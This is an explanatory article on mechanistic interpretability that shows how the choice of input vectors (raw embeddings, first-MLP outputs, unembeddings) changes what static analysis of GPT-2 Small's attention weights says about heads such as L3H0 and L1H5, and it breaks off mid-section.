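# Choosing the input basis when reading attention weights, and how the choice changes conclusions

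## How attention weights are read, and the input the reading assumes

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and scores every possible next word or word fragment. It stores what it has learned in its weights, large matrices of numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to work out which procedures those weights implement. Much of their evidence concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one place in the text to another. Many of the best-studied heads are in GPT-2 Small, a model with about 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019.

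Researchers study attention heads in two ways. Dynamic analysis runs the model on text and records what each head does. Static analysis multiplies weight matrices together and inspects the product, without running the model. Here, "attention weights" means a head's learned matrices, though much of the literature uses the term for the percentages that those matrices help produce, which the head assigns to earlier words during a run. Static analysis covers the whole vocabulary at once, while dynamic analysis covers only the prompts tested, and a head may behave differently on others. But a head's matrices act on vectors, and none of their rows or columns corresponds to a word such as "Paris" or "the". To draw conclusions about words from the matrices, a researcher must first choose a vector to represent each word. This set of vectors is called the input basis, using "basis" loosely. Two careful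 researchers who choose different input bases can reach opposite conclusions about what the same head does.

### From text to scores

The model works on tokens, which are common words, word fragments and punctuation marks. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix, W_E, holds one vector per token (768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small), and the model first looks up the vector for each token in the text. GPT-2 then adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position.

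From here on, each position has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every later layer adds its output. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, each with an attention block of twelve heads followed by an MLP (feed-forward layer). The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. At the end, the unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a token's input vector and its output direction are the same. Many other models use separate matrices.

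The model also applies LayerNorm before every attention block, every MLP and the unembedding. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write LayerNorm as a map from a vector z to ((z − μ)/σ) ⊙ γ + β, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of z, γ and β are learned scales and offsets, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

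Every component adds to the residual stream, so the logits are a sum of contributions, and a single head's direct share can be calculated separately. More importantly for this subject, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The 300th number in a residual vector therefore has no meaning of its own, and neither does any single entry of a head's matrices. Tokens keep their identity under rotation, so the standard reading begins and ends with them.

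### The two tables

Take one head, and let x_j be the vector it receives at position j. The head first computes a value vector, W_V x_j. At position i it then takes a weighted average of the values at positions up to i, with attention percentages A_ij, and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O. Elhage and colleagues collapse these steps into one:

output at i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V.

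The percentages come from a second calculation. Position i supplies a query, W_Q x_i, and position j a key, W_K x_j. Their dot product is the attention score:

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

The head divides the scores by the square root of its dimension (64 in GPT-2 Small), and softmax turns them into percentages. W_QK thus determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it adds when it attends there. The two are separable in that, if the attention percentages are held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its inputs.

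To get from vectors to tokens, multiply the output by W_U. If a head attends entirely to position j, its direct effect on the logits is W_U W_OV x_j, apart from the scaling in the final LayerNorm. Now choose one vector for every token in the vocabulary, stack them as the columns of a matrix X, and the result is a table:

OV table = W_U W_OV X.

Each column belongs to a token the head might attend to, and the entries down the column show how far attending to it would raise or lower every possible next token. The same move on the attention side gives

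QK table = X_qᵀ W_QK X_k,

with a row for each token that might do the attending and a column for each token it might attend to.

Elhage and colleagues set X = W_E throughout and read the results for small models with one attention layer and no MLPs. Together, the two tables describe what they call skip-trigrams, each made up of an earlier token, the present token, and the next token whose probability changes. Most heads in their one-layer model copied, meaning that they raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. The tables also revealed some odd failures. A head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay", because one table links "keep" to the present token, the other links "keep" to the next token, and neither table covers all three tokens.

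Entries of the QK table can be compared only within a row, because softmax works on one query at a time and there is no agreed way to put different queries on a common scale. The tables are also huge, with about 2.5 billion entries each for a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens.

The derivation holds for any vector that might stand in the stream, not just those in W_E, so X can be chosen freely and separately for the query, the key and the value. The key and the value can need different choices even though, in the running model, both come from the same vector at a position. This is because X stands in for the part of that vector which the head uses, and W_K and W_V can pick out different parts. The query often needs a different X from both. For a head late in GPT-2 Small, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses unembedding vectors as queries, since the stream at the attending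 position already carries a prediction by that layer, and outputs of the first MLP as keys and values.

### Scores that compress a table

Nobody can look through 2.5 billion numbers, so published claims about heads usually rest on a summary score.

The eigenvalue copying score treats the OV table as a map from combinations of tokens to combinations of logits. An eigenvector is a combination that the map only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue λ is the stretching factor. A positive λ belongs to a group of tokens that, on balance, promote one another. The score is

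Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|,

which is +1 if every eigenvalue is positive, −1 if every one is negative, and near 0 for a random matrix. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a second-layer head whose OV circuit resembles a negative identity matrix; an exact negative identity would score −1. Researchers apply the same formula to QK tables, where a positive value suggests that tokens attend to tokens like themselves. By this measure Elhage and colleagues counted 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model as significantly copying, which agreed with what they saw when they inspected the tables by eye.

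The input basis affects this score only through the product X W_U, which is the sum over the vocabulary of each token's input vector times its unembedding vector. Swapping the two factors of a matrix product leaves its non-zero eigenvalues unchanged, so the large table W_U W_OV X has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the small matrix W_V (X W_U) W_O, which is 64 by 64 in GPT-2 Small. Changing X therefore changes the head's score even though the head itself stays the same.

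Elhage and colleagues are frank that the score is imperfect. The eigenvalues add up to the same total as the diagonal of the table, and the diagonal holds each token's effect on itself, so the score amounts to a kind of average, and an average can hide exceptions. A table with only two tokens is enough to show it:

| | attend to token 1 | attend to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| effect on logit of token 1 | −1 | −3 |
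| effect on logit of token 2 | +2 | +4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is +1, the maximum. But attending to token 1 lowers the logit of token 1 and raises the logit of the other token.

Diagonal rank detects such cases. It is a token's position in its own column of the OV table when the entries are sorted from highest to lowest. Rank 1 means that attending to the token promotes it more than any other token in the vocabulary. In a QK table, the sorting is done within the token's row, so rank 1 means the token's best match is itself. For a head that suppresses tokens, the ranking starts from the most negative entry. Papers report the median rank or the share of tokens at rank 1.

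A top-k hit rate is a looser and more flexible measure. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, take a list of token pairs that express some relation, such as France and Paris, and compute the share of pairs in which the second token is among the k highest scores for the first. Copying is the special case where both tokens in the pair are the same. For GPT-2 XL they set k to 1 for copying and 10 for most other relations, and they count a head as implementing a relation if the rate is at least 15%. They chose this threshold by comparison with randomly initialized heads, and it is low enough that a head can meet it while missing 85% of the pairs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how GPT-2 Small works out who receives an object in sentences about two people, uses a "copy score", the share of samples in which a name is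 among the top 5 logits after its vector passes through the head. These vectors are states recorded from sentences, whereas Elhelo and Geva use one fixed vector per token. Two hit rates are comparable only if they use the same k, list of tokens and input basis.

Searching the whole table for the largest entries, without ranking by token, favors tokens with long input vectors, because a long vector produces large entries whatever the head does with it. Elhelo and Geva therefore looked for the tokens whose vectors the head lengthens most relative to their original length, and listed the top outputs for those tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the mappings found this way barely overlapped with the largest raw entries (the average Jaccard overlap was 0.01, where 1 means identical sets).

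### Where raw embeddings are exact, and where they become an assumption

In a model with a single attention layer and no MLP, the heads receive the raw embedding as input because no earlier layer has changed the residual stream. The tables therefore show the model's actual computation, organized by token. Two qualifications apply even in this case.

Normalization is the smaller one in such a model. Elhage and colleagues fold LayerNorm's centring and learned scales into the neighbouring matrices, and they note that in the first layer one can apply the whole operation to each embedding vector beforehand and then forget about it. (In a full-sized model it can reorder the entries of a table.)

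Position can matter much more. The models of Elhage and colleagues add position vectors only when computing queries and keys, so these vectors don't affect the OV table. GPT-2 adds them to the residual stream, so they also reach the values. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a one-layer model with two heads, a vocabulary of eight tokens, and no MLPs or LayerNorm. It learned to name whichever of two people a short sequence mentions only once. The W_E-based QK table of its first head has an eigenvalue score of −0.06, which on its face suggests that the head has no strong preferences. Adhikari then replaced all the name embeddings with their average, so that the model could no longer tell the names apart, and the first head's attention pattern looked the same as before. The head attends by position, which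 the token table omits even though it is exact.

In a second attention layer, W_QK acts on the stream as the first layer has left it, so a second-layer head receives the embedding plus whatever the earlier heads have brought in from other positions. The number of terms grows quickly. In the attention-only setting of *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), the stream at one position after two successive heads is a sum of eight terms, four token embeddings and four position embeddings, most of them transformed by the heads that moved them. A table built from W_E describes one of these terms correctly. That term may or may not matter to the later head, and in the best-known case, where one head builds on the output of another, it is the wrong term to look at.

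In an attention-only model, one can expand the residual stream into a sum of linear paths and study each path separately, provided the attention percentages are held fixed. MLPs prevent this expansion because they contain a non-linear function, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. In GPT-2 Small, only the twelve heads in the first layer come before any MLP. We can only hypothesize that the other 132 heads respond to raw embeddings.

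Many papers adopt the hypothesis anyway. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extend it to every weight matrix at every layer. Let E be the embedding matrix and E′ a right inverse of it, so that EE′ is the identity. Any hidden state x, written as a row vector, then equals (xE)E′, so xE can serve as a list of coordinates, one for each vocabulary item. Rewriting a head's matrices in these coordinates is exact. But people can only read the few largest coordinates, and an exact inverse worked badly for that. Dar and colleagues replaced it with the transpose of E, which makes the rewriting approximate, after tests on GPT-2 Medium suggested that the transpose keeps the top entries usable. With the transpose, the tables are the same ones that raw embeddings produce, even for heads whose actual input may not resemble any raw embedding. Elhelo and Geva likewise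 feed raw embeddings to every head of models as large as Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, though they check the results against running models.

### The candidate inputs

The alternatives to W_E differ mainly in how much of the model's own processing they let in before the head.

| Input | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw embedding, W_E | The token's identity as first looked up | Position, other tokens, every earlier layer |
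| Output of the first MLP (MLP0) alone | What that layer adds for the token | The raw embedding, other tokens, later layers |
| W_E plus the MLP0 output | The token's state after the first MLP, without context | Other tokens, later layers |
| Context-free residual state | All processing before the head, with attention limited to the token and the start token | Anything the rest of the text contributes |
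| State recorded on real text | Everything the head receives | Generality: one token has many such states |
| Unembedding vector, W_U | The direction that raises a token's logit, as a stand-in for a prediction | Whatever else the stream holds at that position |
| Learned features | Directions that a separate training procedure finds in recorded states | Whatever that procedure fails to reconstruct |

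Any of these can go in before or after LayerNorm, which nearly doubles the list.

The second and third rows are easy to confuse because people use "effective embedding" for either. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) presents both the plain table W_U W_OV W_E and an "effective" one, W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E), which drops the raw embedding. McDougall and colleagues do the same. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) also describes its input as the output of the first MLP layer, but the equation below that description adds the MLP's output to the embedding. The two versions can give different scores for the same head, so the formula is worth checking as well as the name.

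A reading can also use data without choosing a vector for each token. When *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares the OV matrices of different heads, it weights each direction of the residual stream by how much real data vary along it, because similarity in directions along which the data don't vary is of little interest. This weighting is still a choice about inputs, based on the statistics of the data.

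### A sign flip in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and there is no LayerNorm. Token a has the embedding (1, 0) and b has (0, 1). The logit for a is the first entry of the final vector, and the logit for b is the second. Given an input (x1, x2), the head writes −0.5 x1 + x2 into dimension 1 and nothing into dimension 2.

When given the raw embedding of a, the head lowers a's logit by 0.5. Attending to a therefore makes the model less likely to predict a, which looks like suppression.

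Now suppose the first MLP adds (0, 2) to the stream when the token is a. The head comes after that layer, so it receives (1, 2) and adds −0.5 + 2 = +1.5 to a's logit. With this input, the same weights describe a head that copies. With the MLP output alone, (0, 2), the score is +2.

The summary scores reverse along with the sign, though the arithmetic is correct for both inputs. Suppose the MLP adds nothing for *b*. With raw embeddings, the OV table has eigenvalues −0.5 and 0 and a copying score of −1, and *a* ranks last in its own column. With the state after the MLP, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0, the copying score is +1, and *a* ranks first.

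The head's output is linear in its input, so the total score for a, +1.5, is the sum of −0.5 from the embedding and +2 from the MLP. The raw-embedding table gives one term in the sum correctly, but it is misleading when another term is larger and has the opposite sign.

Attention scores are harder to split, because the input appears on both sides of W_QK. If the input is the embedding plus the MLP output, the score has four terms: embedding with embedding, MLP with MLP, and two cross terms. Suppose W_QK has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 0), and the query and key both come from a. Using raw embeddings on both sides gives +1, which mildly favors a attending to itself. Using MLP outputs on both sides gives 0. Using the full state gives −3, because it adds two cross terms of −2 each that neither of the simpler tables includes.

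The head in the example receives (1, 2) if nothing else has written to the stream in between. But components can also erase what earlier layers have written, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this. If something had cancelled the original embedding before the head ran, (0, 2) would be the better description. We can't determine whether that happened from the head's weights alone, so we have to measure the rest of the model.

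## Why the first MLP layer is often counted as part of the embedding

GPT-2 saves memory by using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which is called weight tying or tied embeddings. A separate output matrix would add 50,257 × 768, or about 38.6 million, parameters to GPT-2 Small's 124 million. But with tied embeddings, the raw embedding of "Paris" points in the direction that raises the logit for "Paris", so it also acts as a prediction that the next token will be "Paris" again. Some researchers suspect that GPT-2's first MLP layer, MLP0, works around this by writing the token's identity into the residual stream a second time, in a form that isn't also a prediction. If so, most heads after the first layer get their information about tokens from MLP0, and static analysis should use MLP0's output as their input instead of W_E.

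### One matrix for two jobs

The conflict is easiest to see in a model with no layers, which looks up a token's vector and maps it directly to the logits. Its table of scores is W_U W_E. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack", so that entry should be high. Despite its name, the unembedding doesn't need to undo the embedding for this task.

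With tied embeddings, W_U is the transpose of W_E, and the score for token b after token a is the dot product of their embeddings, e_a · e_b. Bigram statistics don't fit this form. Dot products are symmetric, so "Obama" after "Barack" must get the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". Tokens also tend to score themselves highly. Since the squared length of e_a − e_b can't be negative,

e_a · e_b ≤ (|e_a|² + |e_b|²) / 2,

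which means that in any pair of tokens, at least one scores itself at least as highly as it scores the other. The token with the longest vector always ranks itself first. English rarely repeats a word immediately, so most of these predictions are bad ones.

A full-sized model has the same problem, because the raw embedding stays in the residual stream until the end unless something cancels it. Arora, an interpretability researcher, observed in a forum discussion that multiplying GPT-2's embeddings directly by its unembedding almost always gives the input token the highest score.

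Later layers can outweigh or cancel this contribution. McDougall and colleagues speculate that heads that suppress repeated tokens may form partly to do this. But they also found weaker heads of the same type in the Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so tying can't explain those heads.

### Evidence that MLP0 carries token identity

If the model cancels the raw embedding, it also loses the record of which token is at that position, which a head that copies names needs. A second copy of that information, written in directions that affect the logits less, would solve the problem. MLP0 is well placed to write this copy because all 132 heads after the first layer can read its output, and its non-linearity lets it give tokens new vectors that no single matrix could produce from the old ones.

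The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens interpretability library, offers the guess that MLP0 acts as an extension of the embedding, that later layers mostly read MLP0's output when they need the input token, and that this happens because the embedding and unembedding weights are tied. It describes the evidence as only suggestive.

Some of that evidence comes from disabling MLP layers. *Interpretability in the Wild* used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and measured how far the logit for the right name, Mary, exceeded the logit for John. It then replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average over similar sentences containing other names. Replacing MLP0's output made the model favor the wrong name. Replacing any other single MLP's output had little effect, although replacing the outputs of all eleven later MLPs together reduced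 the logit difference about as much as replacing MLP0's alone.

The TransformerLens tutorial locates the effect more precisely. It pairs prompts that differ in one token, the repeated name, and copies one layer's output at one position from one run into the other. Among the MLPs, only MLP0 makes much difference, and only at the position where the prompts differ. We would expect this if later layers use MLP0's output to identify the token there. But the tutorial uses just eight prompts, and it suggests that the result reflects a general fact about MLP0 more than anything about this task.

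These experiments show that the model needs MLP0, but not whether later layers also need the raw embedding. Testing that requires keeping MLP0 and removing W_E.

### Deleting the raw embedding

McDougall and colleagues ran that test on GPT-2 Small, following a finding they credit to Ryan Greenblatt in their 2023 preprint. They ran the first layer normally, so MLP0 still received the raw embedding. After MLP0 had added its output to the residual stream, they subtracted each token's W_E vector and ran the other eleven layers on the result.

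They measured the loss, the average −log of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token, so lower is better. They scored the first 1,024 positions of each of 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, for about three million predictions. The loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rose from 4.75% to 4.76%.

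The improvement is tiny, but the model did no worse after losing the only vector that a W_E table uses. For a typical prediction, the layers after the first barely depend on the raw embedding. This is a good reason to distrust a W_E table for a late head in GPT-2 Small until other evidence supports it.

But the result doesn't show that every head reads only MLP0. The subtraction removes W_E from the input of every later head and MLP, but it also removes W_E's direct effect on the output, which favors repeating the current token. If removing that effect helps the model, it could hide some of the harm from changing the inputs. A better test would subtract W_E only from what the later heads read and leave it in the final sum. An average over three million predictions can also hide a head that relies on W_E only in rare cases.

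The test also doesn't establish that MLP0's output alone is the right input. The test subtracts W_E, but in normal operation a second-layer head receives it along with everything else, unless MLP0 or something else has cancelled it. Suppose MLP0's output includes a vector that cancels half the embedding. The head's actual input then contains half of W_E, while "MLP0 alone" contains minus half of it. We can't determine from the loss which description suits a given head.

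### Three vectors that share a name

At least three vectors are in use as "the embedding after MLP0". Write e for a token's raw embedding, p for its position vector and a for what the first layer's heads add at that position. Leaving out LayerNorm, they are

MLP0 alone: MLP0(e)

MLP0 plus W_E: e + MLP0(e)

recorded state: e + p + a + MLP0(e + p + a)

Each of the first two gives a token one fixed vector, so either can fill a table covering the whole vocabulary. The recorded state differs from sentence to sentence because a depends on the surrounding text. Both a and p also go through MLP0's non-linear function, so they can change its output for the token rather than just add a term to the state.

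The copy score in *Interpretability in the Wild* uses the state recorded at each name's position just after the first MLP. This is closer to what the head receives in a real sentence, but the vector may already hold information from neighbouring tokens. A high score therefore doesn't strictly show that the token's identity alone produced the result.

McDougall and colleagues use the term "effective embedding" in two ways in the same paper. In the main text and glossary, it means MLP0's output alone. An appendix, however, describes the MLP0 input in one chart as identical to the effective embedding except that it lacks W_E, which implies that the effective embedding is the sum of W_E and MLP0's output. The appendix also treats MLP0's output and this sum as separate inputs. For the two heads it tests, switching between them on the key side barely changes the median diagonal rank, so the inconsistency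 matters little there, but it may matter for other heads or models.

McDougall and colleagues say they ablate attention when computing the effective embedding, which excludes information from other tokens. If that means setting the output of the first layer's heads to zero, it also discards whatever those heads write when a token attends to itself. That part depends only on the token, so an input meant to include all context-free processing would keep it.

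### GPT-Neo and its shared offset

GPT-Neo, an open-source counterpart to GPT-3 from the research group EleutherAI, also ties its embeddings at smaller sizes. Arora measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of token embeddings in the 125-million-weight version and in GPT-2 Small, which is almost the same size. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.96 for GPT-Neo and 0.225 for GPT-2 Small. On its face, this suggests that GPT-Neo hardly distinguishes one token from another.

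Another participant in the discussion traced the similarity to a large offset shared by all of GPT-Neo's token embeddings. The embeddings have an average length of 11.4, and their mean over the vocabulary has a length of 11. Nearly all of each vector is therefore the shared offset, and the part specific to the token has a length of only about 3. The offset alone would give an average cosine of (11/11.4)², or 0.93, which matches the value this participant measured. After they subtracted the mean, the average fell to 0.0024, but centring almost guarantees a value near zero because the dot products of centred vectors cancel out. The average absolute cosine was 0.18, which is better evidence that the remaining vectors point in varied directions.

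The offset changes what a raw embedding predicts. Write each embedding as m + d, where m is the offset and d is the part specific to the token. The score for b after a is then

(m + d_a) · (m + d_b) = m·m + m·d_a + m·d_b + d_a·d_b.

The first two terms are the same for every b, so they don't affect the ranking. Of the other two, m·d_b doesn't depend on a, and it can easily be the larger because m is so long. In practice, Arora found that the token with the longest vector ranked first, whatever the input token was. Tying alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a raw embedding predicts its own token, and the argument for re-encoding in GPT-2's MLP0 has to be checked before it is applied to GPT-Neo. One guess in the discussion was that GPT-Neo does its conversion in the last layer instead, which would make that layer part of the unembedding. It was based on a report that GPT-Neo's intermediate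 states yield sensible predictions only if you run them through the last layer first.

The offset also affects static analysis. In an OV table built from GPT-Neo's raw embeddings, every column includes the same term, W_U W_OV m, which makes tokens seem more alike than they are. LayerNorm doesn't generally fix this, because it centres each vector separately instead of subtracting the average vector over all tokens. A researcher can subtract m to compare tokens, but the running model's residual stream contains m, so the centred table describes differences between tokens and not the head's full output.

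### Models with separate matrices

If tying makes MLP0 so important, the effect should be weaker in models that don't tie, and many current models don't. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. Whether a model ties depends largely on its size, because tying removes a smaller share of the weights in larger models. It would remove 37% of the weights in the smallest Pythia model but less than 5% in the one with 2.8 billion weights.

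*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on how tying affects the embedding. It compares two training runs of OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied, with the same core architecture but different versions of the training data. Separately trained models use different coordinates, so the paper fits a linear map from one matrix to the other before computing the cosine similarity between matching tokens. The tied matrix resembled the untied model's output matrix (0.719) much more than its input matrix (0.525). The same comparison between GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) and Pythia-2.8B (untied) gave 0.637 for the output matrix and 0.507 for the input matrix.

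Training may explain why a tied matrix resembles an untied output matrix more than an untied input matrix. A tied matrix receives corrections both as an input and as an output, and in the first 1,000 steps of training a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the correction signal came from the output side. When Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input side's corrections by five, the matrix's similarity to the untied output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369 after 10,000 steps, and its similarity to the untied input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, as expected. These shifts are small and come from one run per setting, so they are weak evidence. The match with the output matrix, however, is large and appears in both pairs of models.

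Vector lengths follow the same pattern. After 10,000 steps, lengths in both the tied matrix and the untied output matrix rose with token frequency, then fell for the most common tokens. The untied input vectors had hardly changed from their starting lengths. GPT-2 Small seems to have a similar dip, since McDougall and colleagues note that its vectors for function words such as "of" and "the" are shorter than average. Long vectors inflate table entries, so the largest entries of a W_E table in a tied model may partly reflect how common the tokens are.

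These results support the premise that a tied embedding is built mainly for prediction and makes an awkward input. Lopardo and colleagues also found signs of trouble in the early layers when they trained a simple translator to turn each layer's state into the model's final prediction. At the input, the remaining error was about 9.2 bits for the tied model and 7.0 for the untied one, though they concede that later layers may make up for the difference. None of these measurements isolates MLP0. A direct check would be to subtract W_E after the first MLP in each of the two OLMo-1B runs, as McDougall and colleagues did in GPT-2 Small, and compare the losses. If GPT-2 doesn't need its raw embedding because of tying, the loss should rise more in the untied model.

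## Heads that match or avoid identical tokens

To find out which vectors a head uses, it helps to start with a head whose behaviour on text is known and simple enough that it is clear what its table should look like. L3H0 in GPT-2 Small (layer 3, head 0, both counted from zero) is such a head. If the current token has appeared earlier in the text, L3H0 tends to attend to the earlier copy. Researchers call heads that do this duplicate token heads.

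### A head that finds earlier copies

*Interpretability in the Wild* measured this behaviour on sequences of random tokens that repeat after 100 positions. For each token in the second half, it recorded how much attention went to the copy 100 positions back. L3H0 was among the three heads with the highest average, along with L0H1 in the first layer. Grammar and meaning can't explain the attention because the tokens are random, but a head that always attends 100 positions back, whatever token is there, could also produce this result.

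Evidence from another method makes that unlikely for L3H0. *Attention SAEs scale to GPT-2 Small* used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activity into a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. It found many features in layer 3 that activate on repeated tokens. Their activity traces back to the earlier copy of the token, not to the token after that copy, and L3H0's weights are prominent in these features.

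If L3H0 matches identical tokens, the median diagonal rank of its QK table should be close to 1. McDougall and colleagues calculated this rank for several choices of query and key, as a contrast to L10H7, the head their paper is about. They scaled every input vector to the same length to imitate LayerNorm. These are the median ranks for L3H0:

| Query vector | Keys: W_E | Keys: W_E plus MLP0 output | Keys: MLP0 output alone |
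|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | 8,050 | 2 | 2 |
| W_E plus MLP0 output | 8,163 | 2 | 2 |
| W_U | 3,491 | 1,910 | 1,937 |

The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the median rank would be about 25,000 if a head's scores didn't depend on whether two tokens were identical. The raw-embedding median of 8,050 is clearly better, but it only puts the typical token in the top 16% of its own row. Someone who had built only the raw-embedding table would probably report a slight tendency to attend to similar tokens. With MLP0's output in the keys, only one other token scores higher than the typical token does in its own row.

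The measured result reverses when only the key vectors change, since both calculations use the same weights, queries and summary score. L3H0 does attend to earlier copies when the model runs, which supports the second reading. However, the median doesn't rule out ranks well above 2 for up to half the vocabulary, and McDougall and colleagues didn't test which part of the key L3H0 depends on during a run.

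### Why the keys make the difference

Take one query vector, x_t, for token t. The score it gives a key k is x_tᵀ W_QK k, so the query picks out a single direction in the residual stream,

r_t = W_QKᵀ x_t,

and the head ranks keys by how far they extend along it. If the key for token s is e_s + MLP0(e_s), where e_s is its raw embedding, the score splits into two parts, apart from the rescaling:

r_t · e_s + r_t · MLP0(e_s).

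The left-hand column of ranks uses only the first part, the raw embedding, and the right-hand column uses only the second. When the query is an embedding, the token's own key ranks near the top only with the second part. Adding the raw embedding back does not change the median rank, so it contributes too little to disturb the match.

A plausible reason is that, during training, L3H0's key weights always acted on the sum of the raw embedding, MLP0's output, and whatever the next two layers had added. If MLP0 writes the token's identity in a form that is easier to use, there was no need for the key weights to recover it from the raw embedding as well.

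On the query side, by contrast, a raw embedding works as well as the sum, with a median rank of 2 for both. The weights can therefore match a raw embedding in the query to MLP0's output in the key, even though they match two raw embeddings poorly. This doesn't show that the query weights use the raw embedding in practice, because the sum contains both vectors and McDougall and colleagues didn't test MLP0's output alone as a query for this head.

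A component shared by L3H0's queries, like the offset in GPT-Neo's embeddings, could also contribute to the poor ranks with raw keys. It would raise some keys' scores for every query, which can push the true match down the ranking. Subtracting the average query before ranking would show how much this contributes.

GPT-2's embeddings are tied, so the W_E and W_U rows would be identical without weight processing. McDougall and colleagues turned on all of TransformerLens's weight-processing options, which multiply the final LayerNorm's learned scales into W_U and subtract the average unembedding vector. With raw keys, the processed vectors improve the rank from 8,050 to 3,491, which is still far from 2. We would expect some improvement if a shared component were part of the problem, but the processing makes both changes at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

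With MLP0's output as the key, the same change of query worsens the median rank from 2 to 1,937. L10H7, by contrast, matches best when the query is W_U. McDougall and colleagues remark that duplicate token heads match much better when the query is an embedding matrix, but for L3H0 this holds only if the keys include MLP0's output. With raw keys, an embedding matrix gives L3H0 a worse match.

MLP0's output is not the right input for every duplicate token head. L0H1 does much the same job as L3H0, and *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), which studied how GPT-2 Small continues lists such as runs of numbers, also found that it responds to repeats of all kinds. But L0H1 runs before MLP0, so a table built from MLP0's output would describe an input that L0H1 never receives.

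### A head that avoids copies

Migliarini's forum post *The self hating attention head* describes L1H5, a head one layer after L0H1 that attends to tokens related to the current one but not identical to it. For example, "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "red" attends to "blue" and "green", but neither attends to itself or its other copies. If the text contains nothing else from the same category, the token attends to the marker at the beginning of the text.

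To measure this, Migliarini shuffled words from several hand-picked categories into one prompt, repeating some of them, and marked the positions each word should attend to. In a prompt containing "purple" twice and "blue" twice, each "purple" should attend to "blue" and not to either "purple". The score is the average of −ln P, where P is the share of a word's attention that goes to the marked positions. It is 0 if all the attention goes there and about 0.69 if half does. L1H5 had by far the lowest score of any head in the model.

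Migliarini then used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average across tokens, to test which inputs L1H5 depends on. The components before this head are the token embedding, the position embedding, the first layer's attention heads and MLP0. Ablating the position embedding or the attention heads had almost no effect, but ablating the token embedding or MLP0 made the score worse.

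On its own, the result for the token embedding would be ambiguous, because MLP0 also depends on it. But the pattern also suffered when Migliarini ablated the path that carries the residual stream around MLP0. This suggests that L1H5 uses the raw embedding directly as well as through MLP0. Migliarini therefore took as the input

E = W_E + MLP0(W_E),

with one row per token. For L1H5 this is close to a full description of the stream, because no other layer comes between MLP0 and the head. What it omits is position and the output of the first layer's heads, which are the two things the ablations found unimportant. That finding comes from shuffled word lists, however, where neighbouring words carry almost no information. In ordinary sentences the first layer's heads may matter more.

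Using E as the input on both sides gives a token-to-token table, E W_QK Eᵀ in this row layout. Within a category such as colours, the scores are high except on the diagonal. The ten best matches for "red" include several spellings of "green" and "blue", plus "Yellow" and "White", but no form of "red". The head also avoids spelling variants. For example, "east" doesn't attend to "East" or "Eastern". When Migliarini grouped 3,000 common English tokens by their scores in this table, the clusters followed meaning fairly closely.

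Migliarini also plotted the average score against the cosine similarity of the two tokens' vectors. The score peaked at a similarity of about 0.95 and was lower for identical vectors. The exact peak is uncertain because few pairs had similarities outside the range 0.6 to 0.9. Most of these similarities are far above the average of 0.225 that Arora found between GPT-2 Small's raw embeddings. If the plot uses E, as the rest of the analysis does, then MLP0 adds a large component that all tokens share, and a given cosine similarity means something quite different in the two input bases.

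### Do negative eigenvalues explain it?

The post explains the avoidance through the symmetric part of W_QK,

W_sym = (W_QK + W_QKᵀ)/2.

The rest of W_QK contributes nothing when the query and the key are the same vector. If W_sym has eigenvectors p_i and eigenvalues λ_i, a token with vector x gives itself the score

xᵀ W_sym x = Σ λ_i (p_i · x)².

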